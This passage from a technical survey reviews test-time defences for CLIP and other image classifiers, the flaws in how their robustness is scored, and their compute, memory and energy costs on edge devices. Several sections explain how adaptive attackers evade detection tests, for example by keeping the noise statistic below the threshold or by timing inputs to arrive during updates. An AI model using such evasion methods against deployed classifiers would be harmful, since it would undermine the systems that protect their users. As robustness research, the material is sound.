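A counterattack leaves the prompt alone and perturbs the image a second time. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, look for the change that moves the image feature as far as possible from where the attacker left it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \; \| f(x'+\delta) - f(x') \|_2 .$$

The objective contains no class information. It relies on the attacked feature being in an unusual place, so moving away from it tends to lead back towards normal images. The defender can use a larger budget than the attacker because the defender doesn't have to hide the change.

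This method, known as TTC, is fast. Kim and Um measured 0.49 seconds per image, only 0.06 seconds more than CLIP. But its robust accuracy was just 13.7% on their ten datasets at 1/255, and 4.9% with a vision transformer at 4/255. DOC, a variant that searches in more varied directions, performed about the same.

MAC, a more elaborate version from the designers of SS-TPT, uses several views to guide the counterattack. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) notes that MAC's robustness depends on the choice of transformations, which may not suit medical or satellite images. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) instead optimises a perturbation that should bring the image closer to natural ones, and reports an average improvement of 18.1% over the best earlier defence under AutoAttack.

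Results for these methods vary widely between papers. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), TTC reached 35.8% on attacked ImageNet images and R-TPT reached 60.0%. In the same comparison, anti-adversaries, the defence that strengthens whichever class the model already predicts, raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 1.1% to 78.5%. Such a defence should leave nearly all misclassified images misclassified, so a gain this large is a reason to doubt the test. Malik and colleagues measured an average of 0.7% for anti-adversaries across their 12 datasets at 4/255.

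### Tests for whether an image is clean or attacked

Correcting an image that nobody has attacked can ruin a good prediction. Many CLIP defences therefore start with a test that decides whether to intervene. Defend-CLIP, a 2026 method, adds weak and then stronger random noise to the image and measures how far each moves the image feature. If the distances are $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$, the test statistic is

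$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}} - d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}.$$

Weak noise often moves an attacked image's feature only slightly, while stronger noise disrupts the perturbation and moves the feature much further. Attacked images therefore tend to have a large $r$, and Defend-CLIP corrects an image when $r$ exceeds 0.35. For example, distances of 0.20 under weak noise and 0.30 under stronger noise give $r = 0.5$, so the defence would correct the image. If the second distance were 0.26, $r$ would be 0.3 and the defence would keep CLIP's original prediction.

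An attacker who knows the test can aim for the second case by raising the classification loss while keeping $r$ below the threshold. The defence is then inactive, so the attacker only has to fool ordinary CLIP. Keeping $r$ low restricts the search, but ordinary attacks already reduce CLIP's accuracy to almost zero, so the attacker can probably still find adversarial images that meet this constraint.

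*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, presented at ICML in 2026, identifies this dependence as a general weakness. It reports that six recent test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks, and that their published robustness figures were substantially too high. Each defence measures a quantity assumed to differ between clean and attacked images, and uses it to determine whether to keep or change the static model's prediction. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD, manipulates that quantity. It doesn't need full gradients through the defence, can be added to existing attacks, and markedly reduced the defences' robustness across 13 datasets.

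The abstract describes the six defences by this shared assumption and doesn't name them. TTC and Defend-CLIP fit the description, since both use the effect of noise to recognise attacked images. R-TPT and SS-TPT fit it less well. They adapt to every image and use their measurements only to weight the views, so an attacker can't turn the adaptation off. But the weights still depend on an assumed difference between attacked and unattacked views, and an attacker could try to manipulate them.

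It is unclear whether the designers of any of the six defences have replied. *ATAC* reports nontrivial robustness against adaptive attacks, but it first appeared in November 2025, before CLIP-MAD, so it is not a reply to the criticism. Malik and colleagues' defence came out in August 2026, after the ICML paper, and still relies on a test of this kind.

That defence, ReACT-CLIP, combines Defend-CLIP's $r$ with a measure of how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or recoloured. It intervenes when the sum of the two reaches 0.7. To correct an image, it averages the features of ten noisy copies, then moves the original feature twice the distance to that average, in the same direction. The noise, and therefore the correction, increases with $r$. The method needs 14 passes through the image encoder and no gradients.

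Malik and colleagues found that their test correctly identified 95.4% of clean images and detected 93.2% of attacked images at a perturbation size of 1/255 and more than 99% at larger sizes. These rates apply only to attacks that don't try to evade the test, because every attack they used, including AutoAttack, targeted CLIP without the defence.

### Scores that count corrected mistakes as robustness

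Malik and colleagues also found an error in how earlier work scored defences of this type. The usual procedure is to attack every test image, including those that CLIP already misclassifies, and count an image as robust if the defended prediction is correct. This counts some correct predictions caused by the attack itself as successes of the defence.

Suppose CLIP classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog, with the dog class ahead by 0.5. PGD uses the true label to push the image away from "cat", which increases the lead by 3, to 3.5. With its published setting, Defend-CLIP then moves the feature 1.2 times the distance to the average of the noisy copies. If that average lies where the clean image was, the correction subtracts 3.6 from the lead and puts "cat" ahead by 0.1. The prediction becomes correct because the direction of the attack depended on the true class, and the defence reversed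 it slightly too far. The clean image would have stayed misclassified because there was no attack to reverse.

The data match this explanation. When Malik and colleagues applied the correction to misclassified images, almost none became correct unless the images had been attacked first, in which case up to about two-thirds did. With the strongest corrections, the apparent robust accuracy reached 85.3% at 16/255, above CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, the effect inflated its score by 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255.

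To remove the effect, Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly and left the others unaltered. They then re-tested the main defences with ten-step PGD, using a CLIP vision transformer and the same 12 datasets:

| Defence | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
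| DOC | 62.9 | 43.7 | 32.4 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

Even with this correction, some of the figures can't be true robust accuracies. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. Yet MAC's reported accuracy rises by almost ten points between those two budgets, and ReACT-CLIP's by 2.5. Malik and colleagues explain ReACT-CLIP's rise by noting that weak attacks are harder to tell apart from clean images, so the defence leaves some of them uncorrected. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 could submit one of these weaker perturbations instead.

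A stricter score would remove both problems by counting an image as robust only if the defence also classifies the clean version and the results of smaller-budget attacks correctly. These versions are all within the attacker's budget. An image that CLIP misclassifies when clean would then count only if the defence corrected it without an attack to reverse. On this measure, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy at 16/255 could be no higher than the 58.5% it reached at 1/255, even before anyone designs an attack to get past its test.

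## Counting the computation, memory and energy of an update

ReACT-CLIP runs its image encoder 14 times to classify one image, while Dent updates a classifier 30 times for each batch. The simplest way to compare such different defences is to express their computation in forward passes. A static model needs one forward pass to make a prediction.

### A formula for the computation

Let $F$ be the cost of a forward pass and $B$ the cost of a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each update needs one of each, and the defence then needs another forward pass to predict with the new parameters. A prediction after $K$ updates therefore costs

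$$K(F+B)+F .$$

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also divide the running time of a single update into forward, backward and "reforward" passes in their paper on *AdaShadow*, a system for fast adaptation on mobile devices. By default, Tent skips the reforward pass, so its update takes only $F+B$.

The size of $B$ depends on which parameters the defence updates. Suppose a layer computes $a' = aW + b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to its output $a'$. The backward pass can involve three gradients:

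$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = gW^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = a^\top g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g .$$

The first goes to the layer below, and the other two update this layer. Computing $gW^\top$ and computing $a^\top g$ each take about as many multiplications as the forward pass. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 feature map needs 37.7 million multiplications in the forward pass, and the same number for each of the input and weight gradients. If every weight changes, $B$ is therefore about $2F$, a ratio that *Sparse Weight Activation Training* (2020) also derives.

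Backpropagation can skip $a^\top g$ for a frozen layer, but it still has to compute $gW^\top$ if any earlier layer is being updated. *SlimFit* (2023), a method for fine-tuning transformers with less memory, illustrates this with a three-layer network whose middle layer is frozen. Tent and Dent freeze the convolutions and update only scales and shifts, which need few multiplications, so $B$ should be closer to $F$. It can't fall much below $F$, because some normalisation layers are near the start of the network and the gradient has to pass back through almost every layer to reach them. Fang and colleagues found that updating only the first layer of a network took about as long as updating the last four.

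Measured update times are somewhat higher than these counts imply. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports timings for several adaptation methods with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64 images on a desktop graphics processor (GPU). Tent took 41 ms to produce its predictions and another 56 ms for the update, which makes $B$ about $1.4F$. SHOT-IM, which updates nearly the whole network, took 80 ms for the update, or $1.9F$. Tent's update probably takes longer than the count implies partly because the backward pass has to fetch stored values from memory as well as multiply them. The ratio also depends on the hardware. On a Raspberry Pi 5 with a smaller network, the update took 2.7 times as long as a forward pass for Tent and 6 times as long for SHOT-IM.

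### Comparing the formula with published timings

With $B$ between $F$ and $2F$, one update and a new prediction should take the equivalent of 3 to 4 forward passes, and ten updates and a new prediction should take 21 to 31. Wang and colleagues reported 3.6 for one step of Dent and 25.9 for ten, which correspond to $B = 1.6F$ and $B = 1.5F$. Also learning the width of the blur raised the ten-step figure only to 26.1. Wang and colleagues describe these figures as time in one place and as operations in another. Time seems more likely, because a count of operations that skips the frozen weights should give a figure close to 21 for ten steps.

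If $B$ is $1.5F$, the 30 steps in Dent's main experiments require about as much computation as 76 forward passes, and the six steps of Dent+ require about as much as 16.

Some defences process $M$ views of an image in every update, or repeat the whole search from $R$ starting points. If each search ends with one fresh prediction, the cost becomes

$$R\,\big[KM(F+B)+F\big].$$

If the defence also averages its final prediction over all $M$ views, the last $F$ becomes $MF$. With 16 views, one update and $B = 1.5F$, the total computation is equivalent to 41 forward passes with a single final prediction and 56 with an average.

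The formula also applies to input purification, where all the weights stay frozen and the gradient continues back to the image. Hedge Defense takes 20 steps, so it should take the equivalent of 41 to 61 forward passes, and Croce and colleagues measured 46. SOAP restarts for each of its eleven limits and takes five steps each time on two copies of the image. The formula gives 231 to 341 forward passes for SOAP, well below the measured 518. Part of the difference may be the time spent transforming images and comparing the eleven results, which the formula leaves out.

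If a method runs a second network, the count needs a separate term for it. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* that DDA, which restores images with a separate generative model, was 810 times slower than the static model. MEMO, which adapts to many copies of each image, was 54 times slower.

For prompt tuning, the image encoder needs only forward passes, because the prompt enters through the text encoder. With $C$ classes, the cost is

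$$M F_{\text{image}} + C\,\big[K(F_{\text{text}}+B_{\text{text}})+F_{\text{text}}\big].$$

Ordinary CLIP computes its text features once and stores them, but a defence that changes the prompt has to recompute them for every image. With one update and $B_{\text{text}} = F_{\text{text}}$, a task with 100 classes takes 300 text-encoder passes per image, plus the passes for the views. The number of classes can therefore affect the total computation more than the number of views does.

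### Why small updates still need a lot of memory

During an ordinary prediction, a program can discard a layer's input once no later layer needs it. During an update, it has to keep many of these inputs, because the weight gradient $a^\top g$ contains the layer's input $a$. It also has to store the normalised features, because the gradient of a normalisation scale depends on them. The gradient of a bias or shift depends only on $g$.

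In *TinyTL*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2020) calculated the memory needed to fine-tune a network small enough for a phone, using batches of eight images. Training every weight takes 391 MB. Training only the normalisation layers and the last layer still takes 192 MB, although it changes far fewer parameters. Training only the biases and the last layer takes 32 MB. The calculation treats normalisation as a linear operation, which is correct when the mean and variance are fixed. If a defence recomputes the mean and variance from each batch, the gradient through them again depends on the features, and updating only the shifts saves much less memory.

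In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the inputs to the normalisation layers take up far more memory than the scales and shifts. The network has 11.17 million parameters, of which only 9,600 are scales and shifts. Its 20 normalisation layers fall into four groups of five, and each layer receives 65,536, 32,768, 16,384 or 8,192 values per image, depending on its group. All 20 inputs together contain 614,400 values per image, or about 2.5 MB at four bytes each. For a batch of 128 images, these inputs take up roughly 8,000 times as much memory as the scales and shifts.

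The table gives estimates for the whole network. The first column of figures includes the parameters, plus the gradients and Adam's two running averages for those that change.

| What changes | Parameters and optimiser (MB) | Activations for 128 images (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prediction only) | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| Scales and shifts | 45 | 325 | 370 |
| All weights | 180 | 600 | 780 |

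Updating less than 0.1% of the parameters thus takes almost half as much memory as updating all of them. Even this saving assumes the program stores only one bit per value for ReLU, the operation that sets negative features to zero. PyTorch normally stores ReLU's full output, which brings the activations to about 600 MB in both cases.

More updates take longer but don't raise peak memory, because each update can overwrite the activations from the previous one. Using a smaller model may not reduce activation memory much. Cai and colleagues found that a mobile network with 4.3 times fewer parameters than a ResNet-50 had activations only 1.1 times smaller.

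### Batches with separate weights

Processing images in batches is efficient partly because a processor can read a weight once and use it for every image. In the last group of layers in the ResNet-18, a convolution uses each weight at 16 positions per image, or 2,048 times for a batch of 128. If every image had its own copy of the weights, the processor could use each weight only 16 times before reading another, and would spend more of its time waiting for memory. The 128 copies would also take up 5.7 GB.

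Dent+ avoids most of this by giving each image its own scales and shifts while sharing the convolutions. For 128 images, the scales and shifts take up 4.9 MB. Wang and colleagues describe the difference in computation between Dent and Dent+ as negligible. However, developers often merge the normalisation layers into the convolutions before deployment. Separate scales rule this out because the merged convolutions would have different weights for each image.

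### Operations, time, memory and energy

**Operations** are the additions and multiplications that the formula counts. The number doesn't depend on the machine, but papers differ on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. A lower count may not save time. ETA, which uses the same filters as EATA, learns from only some of the images in a batch, but PyTorch still computes gradients for all of them. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests, ETA took 97.7 ms per batch, compared with 97.1 ms for Tent.

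*Latency* is the time between the arrival of an input and its prediction. Tent's latency is 41 ms, only 2 ms more than the static model's 39 ms, but Tent then spends another 56 ms updating the model while the next batch waits. Dent can't postpone its updates until after the prediction. A GPU works in the background while the main program continues, so timing errors are easy to make. Alfarra and colleagues wait for the GPU to finish before they start the timer and again before they stop it.

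Throughput is the number of inputs processed per second. On Sreeram and colleagues' hardware, the static model processed about 1,650 images per second and Tent about 660. Larger batches usually raise throughput but can increase latency. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs more than four seconds to fill a batch of 128, and the first picture waits that long before processing starts.

Throughput is critical when inputs arrive faster than the defence can process them. Sreeram and colleagues simulated batches of corrupted ImageNet photographs arriving about as fast as the static model could process them, and dropped any that the adapting model couldn't reach in time. Tent processed 41% of the batches and classified 40.3% of the images in them correctly. Counting dropped images as failures, its accuracy was 16.6%, below the static model's 18.2%. Alfarra and colleagues instead let the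 most recently adapted model classify images that arrive during an update. If a defence resets after every batch, the original model would classify those images, so an attacker could flood the system with inputs and hope that the attacked ones arrive during an update.

Peak memory is the largest amount of memory in use at any moment, and it determines whether the defence can run on a device. Calculated figures, such as those for the ResNet-18 above, are usually too low because they leave out the software's working space and the memory used by any other programs on the device.

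Energy is average power multiplied by time:

$$E = \bar P\, t .$$

Suppose a device draws 6 watts for 0.1 seconds during a static prediction, and 8 watts for 2.59 seconds during a prediction with ten updates. The second prediction takes about 26 times as long but uses about 35 times as much energy, 20.7 joules instead of 0.6. If the device draws 3 watts when idle and the tester subtracts this from both power readings, the energy ratio rises to about 43.

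Operation counts are a poor substitute for measuring energy. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) notes that these counts leave out changes in clock speed, how fully the processor is used, and the fixed overhead of starting each GPU routine. They also leave out where the data comes from. Reading from a device's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from memory on the processor chip, according to Cai and colleagues, and the activations for an update are often too large to fit on the chip.

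### Comparing the cost with adversarial training

The owner of a model pays for adversarial training once but pays for test-time updates with every prediction. Let $T_{\text{adv}}$ and $T_{\text{ord}}$ be the costs of adversarial and ordinary training for the same network. The number of predictions at which the two approaches have cost the same is

$$N^* = \frac{T_{\text{adv}} - T_{\text{ord}}}{K(F+B)} .$$

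Beyond that number, adversarial training is cheaper. With $S$ attack steps per image, $D$ training images and $E$ passes through the training set (epochs), the extra training cost is about $SDE(F+B)$. An attack step needs a forward and a backward pass with frozen weights, much like a step of Dent, so $F+B$ approximately cancels:

$$N^* \approx \frac{SDE}{K} .$$

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with ten attack steps per image over 200 epochs (the number Wang and colleagues used for ordinary training), requires 100 million extra forward and backward passes. A defence that makes ten updates per prediction reaches the same total after 10 million predictions. Dent, with 30 updates, reaches it after 3.3 million, and Dent+, with six, after about 17 million. A camera that classifies 30 images a second makes 10 million predictions in less than four days, and a thousand such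 cameras make them in under six minutes.

This calculation favours the test-time defence because it assumes that both approaches protect equally well. On an ordinarily trained network, Dent protects far less than adversarial training does. Adding Dent to an adversarially trained network requires the computation for both, so there is no break-even point. There is also no break-even point if the user can download a suitable robust model, because the user then does no training.

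Other assumptions would favour the test-time defence. The best static models train on hundreds of millions of additional images, and an owner who has to retrain frequently repeats that computation each time. The energy comparison also depends on where the updates run. If an update on a phone uses ten times as much energy as the same computation in a data centre, the break-even point comes after a tenth as many updates.

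### The cost of testing robustness

A gradient attack on a static model costs $F+B$ per step. To attack the full defence, an evaluator has to run all $K$ updates at every step, make the prediction, and then send a gradient back to the image. Even if the attack treats the updated parameters as fixed, each step costs

$$K(F+B)+F+B = (K+1)(F+B),$$

which is $K+1$ times as much as for the static model. Averaging over $n$ random draws multiplies the cost by $n$ again. For a defence with 20 updates and 20 draws, a test that takes ten minutes on the static model would take 70 hours.

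Differentiating through the updates takes even more computation, and the attacker has to store the activations from every update, which takes more than 3 GB for the ResNet-18 with 128 images and ten updates. Attacks that use only the predicted class don't need gradients but have to run the defence for every query. Testing Dent with 30 updates would take about 760,000 forward passes per image if the attack made 10,000 queries, as in Croce and colleagues' test of anti-adversaries.

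A thorough test can take more computation than adversarial training. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images with 1,400 steps each, as in the high-confidence attack on Dent+, and each step also runs a defence with ten updates. This takes 15.4 million forward and backward passes, about 15% of the extra training computation in the CIFAR-10 example. If the defence is random and the attack averages over 20 draws, the test takes 308 million passes, about three times the extra training computation.

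Researchers with limited computing power have to test a slow defence with fewer images, steps or random draws, which makes their published results less reliable. Transferring attacks from the static model avoids most of the computation, since the evaluator runs the defence only once on each finished image.

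## Measuring throughput and energy on edge devices

The compute formula predicts how much more computation a defence needs than a static model, but not how fast a given device will run it. Researchers have timed adaptation on single-board computers, embedded graphics processors (GPUs), a phone and a smart-glasses board. These studies all concern natural shifts such as noise and fog, and none ran a defence against adversarial examples, so the figures here for such defences on small devices are estimates.

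### Three boards in 2022

*Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2022) compares three boards. The Ultra96-v2 has programmable logic, but the study used only its four Arm processor cores and 2 GB of memory. The Raspberry Pi 4 has four faster Arm cores and 8 GB. The Jetson Xavier NX has a 384-core GPU that shares 8 GB with six Arm cores.

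They ran three networks (ResNet-18, a small Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt) on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, in batches of 50, 100 and 200 images. Each network ran without adaptation, with normalisation statistics re-estimated from the batch, and with new statistics plus one entropy update of the scales and shifts, as in Tent. The table shows the Wide-ResNet's time and energy for a batch of 50:

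| Device | No adaptation | New statistics | Entropy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra96-v2 | 3.58 s, 4.47 J | 3.95 s, 4.93 J | 13.35 s, 14.35 J |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 2.04 s, 5.04 J | 2.59 s, 5.95 J | 7.97 s, 19.12 J |
| Jetson Xavier NX (GPU) | 0.10 s, 1.02 J | 0.31 s, 2.96 J | 0.82 s, 7.96 J |

The error rate was 18.26% without adaptation, 15.21% with new statistics and 12.37% with the entropy update. (Bhardwaj and colleagues also give the Pi's static time as 2.4 seconds, so the ratios for that board are approximate.)

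The GPU was the fastest and used the least energy in every column, but adaptation slowed it the most. An entropy update took almost four times as long as a static prediction on the two Arm boards and eight times as long on the GPU. Even re-estimating the statistics tripled the GPU's time. The GPU probably speeds up convolutions much more than normalisation, and for the ResNeXt the forward pass through the normalisation layers was slower on the GPU than on the Jetson's own Arm cores. The slowdown ratio measured on one processor can therefore be a very poor estimate for another.

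Larger batches didn't help. Bhardwaj and colleagues give all three batch sizes for MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, on the Jetson's GPU:

| Batch size | No adaptation (s) | New statistics (s) | Entropy update (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 2.95 | 8.28 |

The entropy update took 33 ms per image with batches of 50 and 41 ms with batches of 200, while the static model became slightly faster per image. At the largest batch size, the update took 33 times as long as a static prediction. MobileNet needs less than a third of the Wide-ResNet's multiplications but has six times as many normalisation parameters, so a network that needs little computation to run can still be demanding to adapt.

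Some combinations ran out of memory. On the Ultra96-v2, the ResNeXt couldn't complete an entropy update with 100 or 200 images, because the data that PyTorch stores for the backward pass took up 3.12 GB with 100 images and 5.1 GB with 200. With 200 images it also failed on the Jetson's GPU, where additional software libraries use part of the 8 GB. Features must account for nearly all of the stored data, because the ResNeXt's 25,216 normalisation parameters, which Bhardwaj and colleagues blame for the failures, occupy only about 0.1 MB. The network itself takes up 26 MB, so the failures couldn't have been predicted from its size.

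The ResNeXt with batches of 200 had the lowest error in the study, 10.15%. Each batch took 70 seconds on the Jetson's Arm cores and used 337 J on the Raspberry Pi.

These absolute times are now mostly of historical interest. Newer boards have replaced two of the three, and the software dates from 2021.

### Newer measurements

When Fang and colleagues built AdaShadow, they first timed the stages of an existing method, EcoTTA, with three networks on a Jetson NX. The backward pass took more than half the total time. EcoTTA reduces the memory needed for adaptation, but with a ResNet-50 it took 42 ms per image, compared with 33.2 ms for Tent and 10.2 ms for the static model. Tent took about 3.3 times as long as the static model, which agrees with the formula's estimate of 3 to 4 forward passes for one update and a new prediction.

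These times are probably per-image averages over a batch, because each throughput Fang and colleagues report is the inverse of the corresponding latency. Their default batch has four images, so someone using Tent would wait about 133 ms for a result. Processing images one at a time may not shorten the wait much, since AdaShadow handled 19.2 images per second that way and 79.6 in batches of four, or about 50 ms per batch in both cases.

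Latency depends far more on the device than on which of these methods is used. EATA took 39.5 ms on the Jetson NX, 318.5 ms on the older Jetson Nano and almost two seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4.

*LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements on a still smaller computer, the Raspberry Pi Zero 2W. With a ResNet-18 processing one image at a time, Tent raised the running time from 0.11 to 0.32 seconds and memory from 44.7 to 48.0 MB. Those increases would be tolerable, but accuracy on abruptly changing CIFAR-10 corruptions fell from 76.3% to 9.8%, about the rate expected from guessing. Batches of 64 raised Tent's accuracy to 69.6%, still below the static model's, and took 101 MB and 0.83 seconds, presumably per image.

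Vision transformers raise the memory requirement again. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) found that methods using backpropagation ran out of memory on an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano with batches of 64. Adaptation without backpropagation can require much less extra memory. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a vision transformer on a Raspberry Pi 5 and adjusted only the features it produced. Adaptation raised the time per image from 663 to 754 ms, peak memory from 1,081 to 1,109 MB, and accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 55.0% to 57.9%.

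Phones and microcontrollers are much further from adapting to every image. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026) describes a system for smart glasses in which a separate computer prepares each update. The glasses' processor, an Arm Cortex-M55, sends a 708-byte description of recent images and receives a 22 kB update. One adaptation took 85 seconds, nearly all of it on a laptop, which generated a set of images and then ran the forward and backward passes. The glasses' processor took 38 ms. When a Samsung Galaxy S23 replaced the laptop, the two stages took 84 and 218 seconds, or about five minutes. That delay might be acceptable when the wearer moves to a new environment, but it is far too long for correcting an attacked image before classifying it. The study leaves the energy use of those two stages for future work.

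### Adapting from time to time

*BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) argues that small devices shouldn't adapt during every prediction. It proposes storing images as they arrive, adapting the model when the device has spare resources, and then freezing it until the next update. Predictions between updates then take no longer than with a static model.

The difficulty is collecting enough images. On CIFAR-10 images with severe noise, a ResNet-26 was 26.9% accurate. Tent did not improve this with 512 stored images or fewer, and reached only 46.2% with 8,192. SHOT, which also trains on the model's own predicted labels, reached 37.1% with 128 images and about 74% with 8,192. When the stored images contained several types of corruption, none of the methods improved accuracy significantly.

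On a Raspberry Pi 4, SHOT's peak memory was 1.08 times that of the static model. The figure for T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier and uses no gradients, was 1.05 times. These increases look small given the out-of-memory failures in other studies, perhaps because software that the static model also needs takes up most of the memory.

Periodic adaptation suits a camera that has moved from daylight to fog, but the update would come too late for an attacked image, which the model would already have classified. The device would also store attacked images to learn from later, and the model's wrong predictions on them could damage it for everyone.

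### Accuracy when the inputs don't wait

In most evaluations, the next batch arrives only after the method has finished the previous one. Alfarra and colleagues instead simulate a stream that delivers images at a constant rate, by default the rate at which the static model can process them. If a method takes $C$ times as long as the static model, with $C$ rounded up to a whole number, it adapts to only one batch in $C$. The most recently adapted model classifies the others.

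They tested a ResNet-50 on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C:

| Method | Error without time limit (%) | Error with time limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| New statistics only | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 64.4 | 82.0 |

Tent, with $C = 3$, lost 4.3 points. SAR was slightly better than Tent without the limit but worse with it. MEMO and DDA adapted to so few images that they performed almost exactly like the static model. SHOT improved slightly, which suggests that updating on every batch had done some harm. SAR regained its lead over Tent when images arrived at an eighth of the static model's speed or slower, but Tent was ahead when they arrived at a quarter of the static model's speed or faster.

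Sreeram and colleagues criticise three features of this test. It ties the stream's speed to the model's, whereas a real camera doesn't slow down for a larger network. It assumes that a second model can run alongside the adapting one without taking resources from it, which is unlikely on a small device. And it rounds up the time a method takes to a whole number of batch intervals, so when batches arrive every 100 ms, a method that takes 101 ms misses as many batches as one that takes 200 ms. Their own test measures time in milliseconds and holds the newest batch in memory until the model is free. They also tested interactive use, where a late answer loses part of its value, and a fixed limit on the total time spent adapting. The method that most often did best without time limits lost in 211 of their 240 timed comparisons.

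If skipped inputs count as failures, a method that processes a share $\alpha$ of the inputs improves on a static model with accuracy $a_0$ only if its accuracy on those inputs exceeds $a_0/\alpha$. For example, if the static model has a robust accuracy of 50%, a defence that processes half the inputs or fewer can't improve on it, even if it correctly classifies all the inputs it processes.

A defence fares better if the static model classifies the inputs it misses, but the benefit shrinks with the share it reaches. Let $r_s$ be the static model's robust accuracy and $r_d$ the defence's. Under Alfarra and colleagues' rule, with a reset after every batch, the overall robust accuracy would be about

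$$r_s + \frac{r_d-r_s}{C}.$$

Dent's largest reported gain on an ordinarily trained network was from 8.8% to 45.4%, at 26.1 times the static running time. Rounding up gives $C = 27$, so the estimate is 10.2%. Even this estimate assumes that the 45.4% is accurate and that the attacker doesn't choose when to send the attacked images.

### A camera at 30 frames a second

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33.3 ms for each. Suppose the static model takes 10 ms per picture and the device draws 10 watts while it is working. Applying the published time ratios for Dent gives these estimates:

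| Processing | Time per frame | Energy per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 10 ms | 0.10 J | 100 |
| One update and a new prediction (3.6×) | 36 ms | 0.36 J | 28 |
| Ten updates and a new prediction (25.9×) | 259 ms | 2.59 J | 3.9 |

The static model keeps the processor busy 30% of the time. One update per frame is slightly too slow, so the camera would have to skip about 7% of its frames. With ten updates, it would skip 87%. Defending every frame with ten updates would take eight such processors and about 78 watts. If idle power is negligible, a 50 watt-hour battery can run the static model for almost 17 hours. Either defence would run continuously and drain the battery in five hours.

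Both starting assumptions are realistic for a small GPU. Fang and colleagues measured 10.2 ms for a static ResNet-50, and Bhardwaj and colleagues reported 1.02 J over 0.10 seconds, which is about 10 watts. But the two studies used different networks and different Jetson boards, so combining their figures gives only a rough guide.

Fang and colleagues measured Tent at 33.2 ms per image, which can replace the estimate for one update. At that speed, the device processes 30.1 frames per second and only just keeps up, with no margin for slowdown from heat. In another of their tests, raising the processor's temperature to 60 °C made adaptation take 1.6 times as long. A similar slowdown here would reduce the rate to about 19 frames per second.

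Bhardwaj and colleagues measured time and energy together, so the example can be repeated with their Wide-ResNet on the Jetson's GPU. The first three rows below are their measurements divided by the 50 images in a batch. Their entropy method predicts before it updates, so the last two rows are estimates that add a final prediction with new statistics.

| Processing | Time per frame | Energy per frame | Basis |
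|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 2.0 ms | 0.02 J | Measured |
| New statistics | 6.2 ms | 0.06 J | Measured |
| Entropy update after the prediction | 16.4 ms | 0.16 J | Measured |
| One update and a new prediction | 23 ms | 0.22 J | Estimated |
| Ten updates and a new prediction | 170 ms | 1.65 J | Estimated |

This smaller network leaves enough time for one update per frame, but not for ten. Ten updates take 85 times as long as a static prediction, whereas the published ratio for Dent is 25.9. Multiplying the Jetson's static time by the published ratio would give an estimate of 52 ms per frame, less than a third of the actual time.

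The table also leaves out the time needed to fill a batch. The first of 50 frames waits 1.6 seconds for the last one to arrive. Processing the batch, with a single update and a new prediction, then takes another 1.1 seconds. The device keeps up with the camera, but its prediction for the first frame comes 2.8 seconds after that frame was captured, which is too late for a door lock or a vehicle.

### A measurement protocol

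Ratios transfer poorly between devices, so anyone considering a defence should measure it on the hardware that will run it. Several recent studies of ordinary inference, without adaptation, use methods worth copying.

1. **Fix the settings.** Record the board, power mode, cooling, room temperature, software versions, number format, batch size and number of updates. State whether the prediction comes before or after the update. A lower power mode doesn't necessarily save energy. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), which measures cucumbers from camera images, reports 42 J per fruit on a Jetson Orin Nano in its 15-watt mode and 73 J in its 7-watt mode, because the slower mode took more than twice as long.

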